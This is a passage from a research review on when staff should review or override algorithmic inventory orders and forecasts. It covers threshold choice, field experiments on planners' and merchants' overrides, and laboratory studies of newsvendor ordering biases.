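When a factory runs out of axles, its production plan still shows how many trucks need them, so the shortage is less likely to hide demand than it would be in a shop.

### Choosing the threshold

The model gives each order a probability that the planner will improve it, and the firm holds every order above a threshold. Imdahl's slides set out three quantities for choosing that threshold: p is the value of an improvement, s is the cost of a held order that the planner doesn't improve, and c is the cost of the planner's time for one review. The value of the queue is

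p × orders improved − s × orders not improved − c × all orders held

Lowering the threshold adds orders with a smaller chance of improvement. At the best threshold, the last orders to enter the queue just break even, which happens when

orders not improved / orders improved = (p − c) / (s + c)

This is a newsvendor calculation. Automating an order that the planner would have improved loses p but saves c. Holding an order that the planner doesn't improve costs s + c. In terms of a single order, the rule is to hold it when

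chance of improvement > (s + c) / (p + s)

It is a version of the general test for review given earlier, with average values for the gain and the harm.

The value of s is easy to get wrong because most of the orders that planners don't improve are ones they leave unchanged, and those take only time. In the draft's queue, planners changed only 938 of the roughly 29,170 orders they didn't improve. At €30 per change, s averages about €1 per order. With p at €100 and c at €1, the threshold is 2/101, so an order is worth a planner's time if it has at least about a 2% chance of improvement.

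A threshold this low may look like a mistake to a manager. In a laboratory experiment listed by KLU, participants set thresholds for a classifier with all the relevant information in front of them. Their choices systematically differed from the threshold with the lowest cost, especially when that threshold was extreme, and raised the cost of wrong classifications by 53% on average. Participants tended towards the threshold at which false alarms and missed cases had equal expected costs, which generally isn't the one that minimises the total. A firm that knows its costs should therefore calculate the threshold rather than leave it to a manager's judgement.

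Using the same p for every order is also a simplification, because a useful change to an order for motors may be worth a hundred times as much as one to an order for bolts. With one threshold for both, the firm would hold an order for bolts that had a 3% chance of improvement and release an order for motors that had a 1.5% chance.

### Learning from orders that nobody reviews

Once the firm starts using the model, planners no longer make decisions on the automated orders. Retraining then depends on the held orders, which are the kind that the model already predicted would benefit from review.

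A model that decides which orders planners review can miss a change at a supplier. For example, a maker of hydraulic pumps has always delivered on time, so the model puts the chance of a useful change at 0.5% and releases all its orders without review. The supplier then starts delivering late, and a planner who saw the orders would improve one in ten. But no planner sees them, so the model has no new improvements to learn from. Recording the automated orders as "no improvement" would be even worse, because each retraining would then add false evidence that the pumps need no attention.

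Imdahl and colleagues include the value of learning when they set the threshold. Reviewing an order may improve it, and the planner's decision also becomes training data whatever the result. In a simple version of the idea, the firm subtracts a value v from the cost of each review:

chance of improvement > (s + c − v) / (p + s)

If each new record is worth €0.50, the threshold in the example falls from about 2% to 1.5%. The firm then reviews some orders at a small immediate loss because the records may improve later choices. The value of a record, v, is hard to estimate, but it should be higher when conditions are changing and lower when the model already has plenty of similar cases.

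The same trade-off appears in ordering itself, where a shop that stocks too little never learns how much it could have sold. In *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) study a method that draws a plausible demand level from what the seller knows so far and orders accordingly. When past orders have been small, the method automatically orders more, which reveals more of the hidden demand. The study is about customers' demand, so it supports the idea of giving something up to gain information but doesn't test it on planners.

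Even with a lower threshold, the model wouldn't hold the pump orders, because their 0.5% is still well below 1.5%. The firm could also send planners a random sample of the automated orders. By the draft's figures, a random 1% would mean 700 reviews and about six improvements, compared with about 19 from the same number of reviews in the model's own queue. Random checks are an inefficient way to collect improvements, but they can reveal changes in orders that the model would never hold.

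### How many improvements the published model kept

The published model automated around 84% of recommendations and kept "three times more" planner improvements than random automation. Sending a random 16% of orders to planners would keep about 16% of the improvements, so the model kept about 48% if the phrase means three times as many, or about 64% if it means four times as many.

The draft makes the first reading more likely. Its model kept at most about 59% of the improvements while holding nearly 30% of the orders. Raising a model's threshold only removes orders from its queue, so with a queue about half the size, the same model could easily keep 48% of the improvements but not 64%. This isn't proof, because the published version may use a better model or different test orders.

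On the likelier reading, the firm would do 84% fewer reviews but lose slightly more than half of its planners' improvements. That can still be worthwhile, since automation also prevents harmful overrides and saves time. But the abstract gives no figure for the harmful overrides, so the main result alone doesn't show how much the firm would gain overall.

The researchers also report that the models kept their predictive performance over time, even though automation removed outcomes from the retraining data and the data changed substantially. This is the more important result for a firm that wants to run such a system for years, because a model that worked only while planners reviewed everything would be of little use.

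### Compared with a rule based on interval width

The model in this study estimates how likely a planner is to make a useful change to an order, which the width of a forecast interval doesn't measure. In the earlier example, the model could learn to release the hot sauce order and hold the bottled water order for review. If nothing in the data distinguished the week of the fun run from other weeks, every water order would get the same 5% chance of a useful change, and all of them would be worth reviewing at the costs in that example.

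A firm can also combine the two approaches by giving the model the interval width as an input. If useful changes are more common when intervals are wide, the model can learn that from the records.

However, the published comparison is with random automation, so it doesn't show how much better the model is than choosing orders by interval width. The firm could test this on the same past orders by holding the 16% with the widest intervals and counting the improvements among them. The other companies' records give some reason to expect width to do poorly. Planners at the British firms helped more on products with steadier sales, and demand uncertainty didn't significantly predict cuts by the supermarket staff.

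Unlike width, the model needs a long record of overrides. At the draft's rate of 1.4%, 5,000 orders a year would give a firm only 70 examples of a useful change. Such a firm may do better with a short list of simple rules until its record grows.

### What past orders can't show

The results come from one manufacturer, whose planners rarely changed the system's orders. At a firm with a worse ordering system, planners might improve far more orders, and automating 84% of orders could be reckless. The inputs that predict useful changes to truck-part orders may also work poorly for fresh food.

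Tests on past orders also assume that planners would behave the same way with a shorter queue. With 16 orders to check instead of 100, they could spend more time on each and might find errors they used to miss. They might also take an order's presence in the queue as a sign that something is wrong with it, and change sound orders to justify the review.

Errors that planners never caught are a harder problem, because they appear in the training data as orders that needed no improvement. If planners overlooked a bad quantity in 2% of the 96,500 orders they left unchanged, they missed 1,930 bad orders, more than the 1,400 they improved. The model would learn to release similar orders without review. This saves time if the planner would have missed the error anyway, but the bad order still goes out. Training on more decisions by the same planners would not correct this. The firm would need other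 evidence, such as an audit of unchanged orders or a direct check for known faults like the recalled parts and supplier shutdowns in SAP's list.

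## Field experiments on letting staff change forecasts and orders

A company can test whether changes by staff help by blocking or ignoring them for randomly chosen products, stores or workers and comparing the results with those elsewhere. Researchers have run such experiments on consumer goods forecasts, vending machine orders and the choice of which car parts stores carry. Staff improved the results in some cases and made them worse in others, sometimes within the same experiment.

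### Forecasts for new and established products

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, worked with a multinational maker of consumer goods that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. Software combining a neural network with ARIMA forecast the retailer's weekly demand for 1,888 SKUs. The researchers randomly assigned each SKU to one of three treatments and kept it there for 50 weeks:

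- no intervention, where the software made the forecast alone (873 SKUs)
- some intervention, where a forecaster could make changes at two of the six steps in the process (746 SKUs)
- full intervention, where a forecaster could make changes at all six steps (269 SKUs)

With some intervention, forecasters could correct the software's estimate of how demand divided between customers and regions, and change the weight it gave to the manufacturer's forecast and the retailer's. Full intervention added checks on the incoming data and more chances to change the forecast, including just before its release. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience and worked on familiar product categories. They knew the company was recording their changes but not that it was comparing treatments.

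The table gives the average forecast error, where 0.81 means the forecast missed by 81% of actual demand. New products had been on sale for less than six months.

| | No intervention | Some intervention | Full intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
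| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

Full intervention more than doubled the error on new products, but halved it on established products 13 weeks ahead. For established products two weeks ahead, some intervention worked best, and full intervention eliminated all of the improvement.

Revilla and colleagues conclude that human intervention makes forecasts for new products less accurate, but their figures support this only for full intervention. Under some intervention, the rise in forecast error from 0.81 to 1.00 is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. At 13 weeks, forecast error under some intervention was slightly lower than with software alone.

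The researchers attribute the harm to people struggling to tell a real change from noise when a product has little sales history. Over a longer period, they argue, forecasters can draw on their knowledge of how similar products usually sell. Another possible cause is that a forecaster can count the same news more than once across the six steps. Someone who adds 20% for a launch campaign at three different steps raises the forecast by 73%. But repeated counting wouldn't explain why full intervention did so well on established products.

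Product age is also a rough measure of uncertainty. An umbrella that has been sold for ten years counts as low-uncertainty even though its sales swing with the weather, and a new pack size of a steady seller counts as high-uncertainty. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether planners should review the forecasts with the widest intervals.

The results for full intervention also come from few products, because the researchers capped that group to limit the forecasters' workload. About 27% of all products were new, so if the share was similar in each group, only about 73 new products had full intervention. A few very inaccurate forecasts could account for much of the 1.99, which has a standard error of 0.50. All the errors come from the last of the 50 weeks, in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting demand.

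The definition of the 13-week error is also ambiguous. It may be the forecast divided by actual demand, in which case 1 would be perfect and a lower figure would not always be better. The main contrast would still hold, because for established products 0.78 is closer to 1 than 1.59 is, and for new products 2.23 is much further from 1 than 1.05 is.

### Car parts that merchants refused to remove

Forecast errors don't show whether a change made money. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured profit at a US retailer of replacement car parts. The decision studied was whether a store should keep stocking a part, not how many to order.

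The retailer's software predicted demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history. It then recommended removing poor sellers. According to George Mason University, where Kushwaha teaches, the merchants rejected more than half of these recommendations.

The trial lasted 12 months. For each part in the main analysis, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchants in the rest. Because the trial compared stores carrying the same part, a part's general popularity couldn't bias the result.

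The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The loss came from mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range. Overrides increased profitability by more than 23% for growth-stage parts, which are fairly new to the market.

George Mason University gives a plausible reason for the difference. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually takes it to a dealer, who buys parts directly from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns a new part's failure rate long before an independent retailer has sold many. Merchants can ask the manufacturer's staff, and interviews confirmed that they often did. For a ten-year-old part, the retailer's own sales already contain much of that information.

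The main weakness is that the experiment covers only one kind of override, in which merchants kept parts that the software had picked out as poor sellers. It didn't test how they would have done with the retailer's best sellers or with order quantities. Removing a part might also reduce a store's other sales, because a customer who needs two parts may buy both elsewhere, but the merchants still did worse when the researchers left out parts that were likely to sell together.

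### Changes to the forecast that the software uses

A later experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), let merchants at a spare-parts chain intervene earlier, by changing forecasts before an inventory algorithm used them. The experiment covered 17,476 products in two groups. The algorithm used its own forecasts for one group, while 24 merchants could first change the forecasts for the other. Profit was 4.92% higher with the merchants' changes.

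The merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, but most of the changes had little effect on profit. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by the previous year's gross margin (unit sales times the margin on each unit). The top tenth accounted for two-thirds of the total gain and the top fifth for 97% of it. In the third and fourth tenths from the bottom, the merchants' changes reduced profit.

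By the same calculation, letting merchants change only the top 30% would have gained about 7% more than letting them change everything. A firm knows last year's margins before it orders, so it could use them to decide what merchants review. The advantage might be smaller in a new trial, because the researchers chose the cutoff using this trial's results.

Margin was a good guide here because the merchants also made better changes to high-margin products. The researchers measured this with the mean squared error, which squares each error before averaging, so large errors count for much more than small ones. The merchants' changes reduced the mean squared error from 2.55 to 1.81 on high-margin products. On low-margin products it rose from 2.18 to 2.69, though that rise could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the difference to merchants having more reason to take care when more money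 is at stake.

### How much a merchant has to know

Kesavan and colleagues also worked out when a change is likely to help. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the merchant's change. The variance of the error after the change is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η)

The covariance, cov(ε, η), measures how the changes vary with the errors. It is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. But the changes also add their own variance, var(η), which is always positive. Merchants reduce the overall variance only if the covariance is below −½ × var(η).

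The same condition can be demanding for the pasta forecast. Suppose the forecast always misses by 20 packs, half the time too high and half the time too low, and a planner changes it by 20 packs each time. A change in the right direction removes the error, and a change in the wrong direction doubles it to 40 packs. The mean squared error is 400 without the planner and 1,600 times the probability of a wrong change with the planner. The planner therefore has to be right at least 75% of the time to avoid increasing the mean squared error.

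A planner must be right 62.5% of the time for changes of 10 packs to be useful, but 52.5% is enough for changes of 2 packs. A planner with only a rough idea of the error should therefore make small changes.

At the spare-parts chain, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065. The covariance counts twice, so the changes removed about 4,130 from the variance and added 2,361, for a net reduction of about 1,770. The merchants knew something about which products had the wrong forecast. They barely moved the average forecast, so they weren't simply correcting a general tendency to forecast too high or too low.

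Better forecasts explain only part of the extra profit. The merchants' changes reduced the mean squared error from 5.98 to 2.35 for growth-stage products, but only from 2.26 to 2.25 for established products. Their changes still raised profit on established products with high margins, possibly because some errors affect the algorithm's decisions much more than others. An error that causes the algorithm to leave a part out of a hundred stores costs more than an equally large error that doesn't change any decisions.

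The main weakness is that the result depends heavily on a small part of the product range. Only 521 products were in the growth stage, and nearly all the gain came from about 3,500 products. The result still held when the researchers trimmed the most extreme profits.

### Why merchants lost money in one trial and made it in the other

The opposite results are puzzling because the two experiments are so similar. George Mason University reports that Kesavan and Kushwaha were planning further work with the retailer in their first trial, so both experiments may involve the same company.

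Product age can't fully explain the difference between the trials' results, because merchants lost money on mature parts in the earlier trial, while profit rose in the later one even though 97% of the products were established. Product value may matter more. In the earlier trial, merchants could act only on parts that the software had flagged as poor sellers, so they would have handled few of the most valuable ones. In the later trial, valuable products supplied nearly all the gain, and merchants either didn't help or did slight harm on most of the rest.

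It may also matter that merchants changed a forecast in one trial and a final decision in the other. For example, a part might earn $20 per sale and cost $12 a year to keep in a store. The software recommends removing it from 60 stores. It forecasts sales of 0.5 a year in 20 of them and 0.3 a year in the other 40. A supplier then tells the merchant that demand will be 50% higher than forecast.

If the merchant raises the forecast by 50%, the forecast becomes 0.75 sales in each of the 20 better stores. The part would earn $15 in each of them against a cost of $12, so the software keeps it there, for a total gain of $60. In the other 40 stores the part would earn only $9, so the software removes it. If the merchant has equally good information but instead blocks the removal in all 60 stores, the $60 gain comes with a $120 loss in the weaker stores, for a net loss of $60.

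This explanation is untested because neither trial randomly assigned merchants to change the forecast or the decision. A wrong forecast change can also do more damage than a single override, since the algorithm may apply it across hundreds of stores.

Asking staff for a forecast and including it in the algorithm may also make them more willing to follow its advice. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, by Kawaguchi, reports a field experiment at a beverage vending-machine business, where an algorithm recommended which products to stock. Workers were reluctant to follow it on average, but more willing once it included their own forecasts. This helps only if the resulting advice is good, and a worker's poor forecast could make it worse.

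### A limit on the number of cuts

A firm can limit overrides to use its staff's knowledge while avoiding some of their mistakes. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested this at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines and 4,000 SKUs, where software decided how much to restock. They randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules: no overrides, unlimited overrides, or no more than two downward overrides per machine each time.

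| Compared with no overrides | Inventory | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| Two downward overrides per machine | −1.28% | No harm found |

Whether free overrides lose money depends on the profit per sale and the cost of holding stock. If a machine holds 500 items and sells 100 a day, these percentages mean about ten fewer items in stock and 1.2 fewer sales a day. At 3 yuan of profit per sale and a holding cost of 0.10 yuan per item per day, the firm loses 3.6 yuan of profit a day to save 1 yuan. Reducing stock this way would pay only if holding an item cost more than about 0.37 yuan a day, as it might for sandwiches that spoil.

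A limit on the number of orders a worker can cut makes them compare possible cuts. Without a limit, they can cut every order that looks a little high without comparing it with others. If they are allowed only two cuts and use one on a doubtful order, they may have none left for an order that is clearly too high.

For example, a worker may think that five orders for a machine are too large. Cutting them would change profit by +10, +6, −2, −4 and −5. Without a limit, the worker makes all five cuts and gains 5. With a limit of two cuts, a worker who can recognise the best cases gains 16, but one who chooses at random gains only 2 on average, less than with no limit. A limit therefore helps if staff can rank their own changes. It also helps if their average change reduces profit, because they then make fewer changes, even if they can't rank them.

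The vending-machine workers seem to have ranked their possible overrides. Workers with a limit on overrides still achieved about two-thirds of the inventory reduction seen without one. If they had made fewer cuts of the same quality, they should also have had about two-thirds of the loss in sales, or roughly 0.8%. Zhao and colleagues found no such loss. They also estimated the effect of an override on the products that workers changed because the rule allowed it, and found that workers with a limit picked better products to override.

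The gains were largest for experienced workers, growth-stage products and products with high incentives. All three results fit the idea that a limit works through the worker's knowledge and care. In a simulation, personalising the policy raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%.

This is stronger evidence for restricting cuts than the simulation in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, because real workers worked under the rule and could adapt to it. Blocking cuts after a stockout requires the firm to know which cuts are likely to be mistakes, while a limit leaves that judgment to the worker.

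The trial's main weakness is that it tested only one limit, two cuts, at one company. Two may be too many for a machine with ten products and too few for one with fifty. A fixed limit also fails when one event affects every product. If the office around a machine closes for a fortnight, the worker should cut nearly all the orders but can cut only two. A firm could add a separate button for closures that changes the machine's whole forecast, leaving the two cuts for problems with single products.

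### Order advice in convenience stores

Some experiments test the ordering system and the manager together. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) introduced order recommendations in some stores of a chain and left the others unchanged. The system forecast demand using a basic moving average of recent sales. Service levels, meaning how reliably the stores met demand, rose by 2.9% without extra inventory, and managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering. Chong reports in *Digitally-assisted empowerment* that the trial covered about 20 stores in mainland China for more than six months in 2019, and cut daily ordering time from 72 minutes to around 45.

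Managers could override any of the system's recommendations. For popular items, they often ordered earlier or in larger quantities than the system recommended, because they expected a rise in demand that the average did not yet reflect. For instance, a heatwave led them to order more drinks. For slow sellers, they tended to put off recommended orders because they feared being left with unsold stock.

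Li and colleagues think these changes complemented the simple algorithm, but their comparison shows only that recommendations plus overrides beat manual ordering by managers. No group of stores had the system order automatically, so the comparison can't show whether the overrides added anything.

A talk abstract, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), describes similar behaviour in a field experiment with store managers and may concern the same trial. Managers postponed recommended orders, placed orders that the system hadn't recommended, and inflated quantities. They departed from the recommendations most when the algorithm was most precise, and followed them more when demand was hard to forecast and their own judgement would have been most valuable. The abstract calls this the "compliance trap" and suggests that managers probably trust themselves with easy forecasts and turn to the software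 for hard ones.

If that pattern holds generally, staff who choose which orders to change would spend their effort on the wrong products. Sending them the orders based on uncertain forecasts might correct this, but only if they could improve those orders.

### Whether people help when demand is uncertain

Revilla and colleagues found that full intervention did the most harm on new products, which they treated as uncertain. Jen Choi and three other accounting researchers found nearly the opposite in *(When) Does Human Intervention in Predictive Analytics Judgments Help Or Hurt?* They studied records from a car-parts retailer whose managers could override a model's recommendations on which parts to stock. They found that human judgement did better than the model when a part had little history or highly uncertain demand.

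This doesn't mean that the managers' overrides were good in general. The researchers' own article in FM magazine gives figures for one product category:

- managers overrode the model in about 48% of decisions
- in 38% of all decisions, they overrode it when they probably shouldn't have
- in about 10%, they left it alone when they might have improved on it

Useful overrides made up about 10% of all decisions and roughly a fifth of all overrides. Managers corrected about half of the recommendations that needed changing, but also changed nearly half of those that didn't.

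Overrides were only slightly more likely for parts with uncertain demand. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and 5.71% higher for parts with volatile demand than for those with steadier demand. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% increase in the odds raises a 48% chance of an override only to about 50%.

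The independent store owners didn't want to tie up cash in stock, and managers tended to accept their wishes. Managers were no more likely to override the model for these owners' stores, but 37% of their overrides there were downward, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. Many of those cuts removed parts that would probably have sold. A firm that monitored only how often managers overrode the model would have missed the problem.

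The managers' place in the organisation also affected their decisions. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary from the accounting body that sponsored the research, reports that specialist analysts dedicated to choosing the range made poorer decisions than generalists. It adds that the value of stepping in depended on whether analysts could get varied information that the model couldn't capture. The conference abstract reports that analysts who were accountable for particular outcomes tended to adopt the views of the people evaluating them.

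The table sets the conflicting results beside those of the two car-parts experiments.

| | Products treated as new or uncertain | What staff could change | Measure | Result for those products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revilla and colleagues | On sale for under six months | Two or six steps of a forecast | Percentage error | No clear harm with two steps, much larger errors with six |
| Choi and colleagues | Little history, or volatile demand | Which parts a store stocks | Quality of the stocking decision | Better than the model alone |
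| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Growth-stage | Whether to keep a flagged part | Profit | More than 23% higher |
| Kesavan and colleagues | Growth-stage | The forecast given to an algorithm | Profit and squared error | Higher profit, error down by 61% |

Part of the conflict comes from the measures, because the same changes can improve one and worsen another. Suppose a planner raises the forecast from 60 to 90 for a part that sells 100 units, and from 4 to 10 for a part that sells 2. The average percentage error rises from 70% to 205%, because the second forecast now misses by four times actual sales. The mean squared error falls from 802 to 82, because the first change removed most of a large miss.

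New products often sell in small numbers at first, so some of the harm that Revilla and colleagues found may be of this kind. But the findings conflict on accuracy as well as between accuracy and profit, because Kesavan and colleagues found that merchants greatly improved accuracy on new parts.

The experiments also differ in how much they let staff intervene. Merchants at the spare-parts chain changed one input and left the rest to the algorithm. In the Chinese experiment, the most similar group was the forecasters who could act at two steps. Their results for new products show no clear harm, so the experiments hardly disagree when these two groups are compared.

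Full intervention on new consumer goods did large harm, but the car-parts results show no similar effect. The best explanation is probably that the car-parts staff had more information that the software lacked. In the Chinese experiment, the software already received scheduled promotions and the retailer's own signals of demand, so forecasters had less to add and were more likely to count the same information twice. Car-parts merchants could ask a manufacturer how fast a new part was selling through dealers, and the software had no access to that information.

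The three car-parts studies agree about new parts, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they used data from the same retailer, as they may have. Choi and colleagues also relied on records of overrides that managers chose to make, so better results on volatile parts could partly reflect which of those parts the managers picked. Of these findings, their result for volatile demand comes closest to testing the review of uncertain forecasts. The British companies' records show the opposite pattern, with planners helping more on products with steadier sales.

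None of these trials used the width of a forecast interval to decide which orders staff would see. A firm could test this by separating orders with wide intervals from those with narrow ones, then sending a random half of each group to planners and releasing the other half unchanged. Width would be a useful rule for choosing what that firm's planners review if review improved the orders with wide intervals more, but not if it improved both groups equally.

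## Laboratory experiments on how people use forecasts, intervals and order advice

In a laboratory experiment, researchers choose the demand distribution and the costs, so they can calculate the best order and measure how far people stray from it. Analysts who study company records have to estimate what the best order would have been. Experimenters can also show some people an interval or a recommended quantity and compare them with people who saw neither.

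### The pull towards average demand

Much of this work builds on *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000). The researchers asked 34 business students to order an imaginary product, the "wodget", for 30 rounds. The students knew that demand in each round was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. Each wodget cost 3 francs in half of the rounds and 9 francs in the other half. Wodgets sold for 12 francs, and unsold ones were worth nothing.

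By the newsvendor rule, the best order is 225 when a wodget costs 3 francs and 75 when it costs 9. The students ordered 177 and 134 on average. Both figures lie between the best order and average demand, which is about 150, a pattern researchers call the pull-to-centre effect. The effect reappeared at both American universities where the experiment was repeated, with 40 students at each (Davis and Flicker, 2023, *Replication Report*).

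| | Best order | Original experiment | Cornell | Texas at Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-profit product | 225 | 176.7 | 196.3 | 177.5 |
| Low-profit product | 75 | 134.1 | 131.3 | 134.5 |

The students' average order would earn 5% less than the best order on the high-profit product and 61% less on the low-profit one. The low-profit product has a margin of only 3 francs, so a few unsold wodgets cancel the profit on many sales.

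Neither a dislike of waste nor a dislike of running out can explain the results, because the first would make people order too little of both products and the second too much of both. Schweitzer and Cachon also tested whether the results arose because people become cautious when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. They raised demand to between 901 and 1,200 so that nobody could lose money. The 44 students in this second experiment had taken a two-hour class on the newsvendor problem and knew it would be in their exam. Those who faced the higher demand still ordered 1,093 when the best order was 1,125, and 1,022 when it was 975.

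Two explanations remained. People may order near average demand because they dislike ending a round with an order far from actual demand, or they may anchor on the average and adjust too little. In the first experiment, the students' orders were 36% of the way from average demand to the best order for the high-profit product, and 21% for the low-profit one.

This habit would reduce orders more when forecast intervals are wide. The newsvendor rule gave orders of 113 packs for the steady product and 140 for the erratic one, both with average demand of 100. A planner who moved only 36% of the way from 100 to those quantities would order about 105 and 115. The shortfall is about 8 packs for the steady product and 25 for the erratic one, whose expected cost rises by about 10%. If planners treat a recommendation the same way, a rule that selects orders with wide intervals for review will send them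 the orders they are likely to cut most.

Ordinary practice doesn't seem to remove the pull-to-center effect. Davis and Flicker list earlier experiments in which it persisted through a hundred rounds of ordering and appeared among professional purchasing managers. *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* reports an exception, in which people could revise their orders almost continuously. According to Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, participants had feedback every few seconds and saw hundreds of outcomes in a short time. A planner who orders pasta for a shop once a week would need years to see as many, and demand would probably change in the meantime.

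The average order also hides differences between people. *Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered* (2014) examined individual orders from an earlier study and a new experiment, and found that the pull didn't describe individuals well. If half of a group ordered the ideal 225 wodgets and the other half ordered 130, the average would be about 177, even though half the group made no mistake. In Schweitzer and Cachon's first experiment, however, most students erred in the same direction, though by different amounts. Of the 33 students, 29 started above 75 for the low-profit product and 26 started below 225 for the high-profit one.

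People can also lose money by changing their orders from round to round when conditions stay the same. Schweitzer and Cachon's students repeated their previous order 64% of the time, moved it towards the last round's demand 25% of the time and moved it away 11% of the time. Schweitzer and Cachon thought that chasing demand in this way had little effect. In three of four conditions in their own experiments, Rudi and Drake found that changes in orders cost more than ordering too much or too little on average. A firm that checks only whether a planner's average order is right could miss these losses.

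### When people see the best order

Unlike Schweitzer and Cachon's students, some participants in *Task Decomposition and Newsvendor Decision Making* (Lee and Siemsen, 2017) had a recommended quantity to accept or change. The paper's three experiments also compared people who entered a quantity directly with people who gave a forecast, an estimate of its uncertainty and a service level. For the pasta, a planner using the second method would enter a forecast of 100 packs, a standard deviation of 20 and a 75% chance of meeting demand, and the newsvendor calculation would give 113.

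Splitting the decision in this way could improve orders, but it could also do worse than direct ordering. This could happen when demand was very uncertain, because errors in people's estimates carried through to the order, or when the best service level was below 50%, because people set the level too high. For a sandwich that the shop throws away at night, the right level might be 25%, but few planners would choose a target that leaves the shelf empty on three days out of four. With the pasta's demand figures, choosing 60% instead would raise the order from 87 to 105.

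Adding suggested quantities made the split method the better one more generally. However, people still anchored when they saw the suggestions, according to the review of earlier research in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*. Showing a planner the best order therefore helps, but the planner may not use it.

A planner's private knowledge makes the calculation harder. Suppose a planner expects a street party to raise pasta demand to 130 packs. Adding the usual 13 packs of safety stock gives 143, but that assumes the planner's forecast is accurate on average. *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms* proposes a method called FIND, which uses past forecasts to turn a manager's single estimate into a probability distribution, from which the software calculates the order. If demand averaged 115 when this planner forecast 130 in the past, with a standard deviation of 15, the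 best order would be about 125.

### Mistaking sales for demand

The supermarket staff who cut orders after a stockout may have mistaken sales for demand, but nobody could observe what they believed. Feiler (2012), in *Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments*, asked people for their beliefs in an experiment run with Jordan Tong and Richard Larrick. For each of 30 periods, 108 undergraduates saw a newspaper company's sales and whether it had sold out, then estimated average demand. Demand had a true average of 575 and a standard deviation of 100, and the researchers varied how much stock the company held.

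| Average stock | Share of periods in which it sells out | Average estimate of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 643 | 25% | 568 |
| 575 | 50% | 548 |
| 507 | 75% | 530 |

All three estimates were too low, and they fell as stockouts became more common. The students knew that sales were incomplete and partly allowed for this. With the lowest stock, their final estimates were 33 above the average sales they had seen. But sales at that stock level average about 492 when demand averages 575, so the students corrected for only about two-fifths of the difference. A statistical rule that used the same records had no significant bias, so the records contained enough information for a better estimate.

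A further experiment linked these beliefs to orders. Feiler asked 76 business students and doctoral students to order a product for which one unit too many cost the same as one too few, so the best order was average demand. Those who saw only sales, and didn't know the true average, ordered 31 units too few. Those who also saw demand after each period ordered 7 too few, a difference that could have been due to chance. When demand has a standard deviation of 100 units, ordering 31 too few raises the expected cost by about 5%. The loss would be larger for a product with a high profit on each sale.

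Feiler found no sign that low sales drove orders lower and lower over the 30 periods. Censoring also made no difference when the students knew the true average demand from the start. A replenishment screen that shows estimated demand next to recorded sales might therefore help, although shop staff would have to trust an estimate, whereas the students knew the true figure.

The published version, *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments*, also calls this the censorship bias. It may be worse for products with erratic demand. Feiler found a larger bias when the hidden values varied more, but tested this with judgements of employees' ability, not demand. *A Behavioral Remedy for the Censorship Bias* (Tong, Feiler and Larrick, 2018) suggests having people write down their own estimate of demand for every period. For example, an employee who writes "about 15" next to sales of ten lasagnes has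 at least had to think about the customers who found an empty shelf.

### Showing people an interval

A prediction interval should help a planner choose an order, because the best order depends on the spread of demand as well as its average. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010) tested this in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?* by asking people to set the next week's production for a series of products. For some people, each unit of underproduction cost twice as much as a unit of overproduction, and for others, overproduction cost twice as much. Each person received either a single-figure forecast, a 50% prediction interval or a 95% prediction interval.

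The intervals didn't improve decisions. They also made people less likely to adjust properly for the difference in costs, although that adjustment was the reason for wanting to know the spread.

It is hard to work out the best order from an interval. If running short of the pasta costs twice as much as having stock left over, the best order is the 0.667 quantile of forecast demand, or about 109 packs. That is about two-thirds of the way from the middle to the upper end of the 50% interval (87 to 113), but only about a fifth of the way in the 95% interval (61 to 139). Neither interval shows where the best order lies within it. Goodwin and colleagues suggest a simple rule for reading an interval and calculate that it would give nearly the best decisions with 85% intervals. An ordering system can avoid the problem by displaying the recommended order.

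Describing the range in words may not help either. In a later experiment, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019, *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*) gave some people only a product's past sales and gave others scenarios for its prospects as well. Those who had the scenarios made production decisions that were further from the best level.

Intervals also affect whether people accept a forecast. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had people choose between their own forecast and an advisor's best guess, which sometimes came with an interval. In all but one of their studies, people were more likely to choose the advisor's forecast when it had an interval, though the difference was not always significant. The effect did not depend on whether the interval was 75% or 95%, or on whether the advice was good. On a review screen, the same effect would lead planners to accept more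 recommendations, both good and bad, so they would make fewer harmful overrides but miss more errors.

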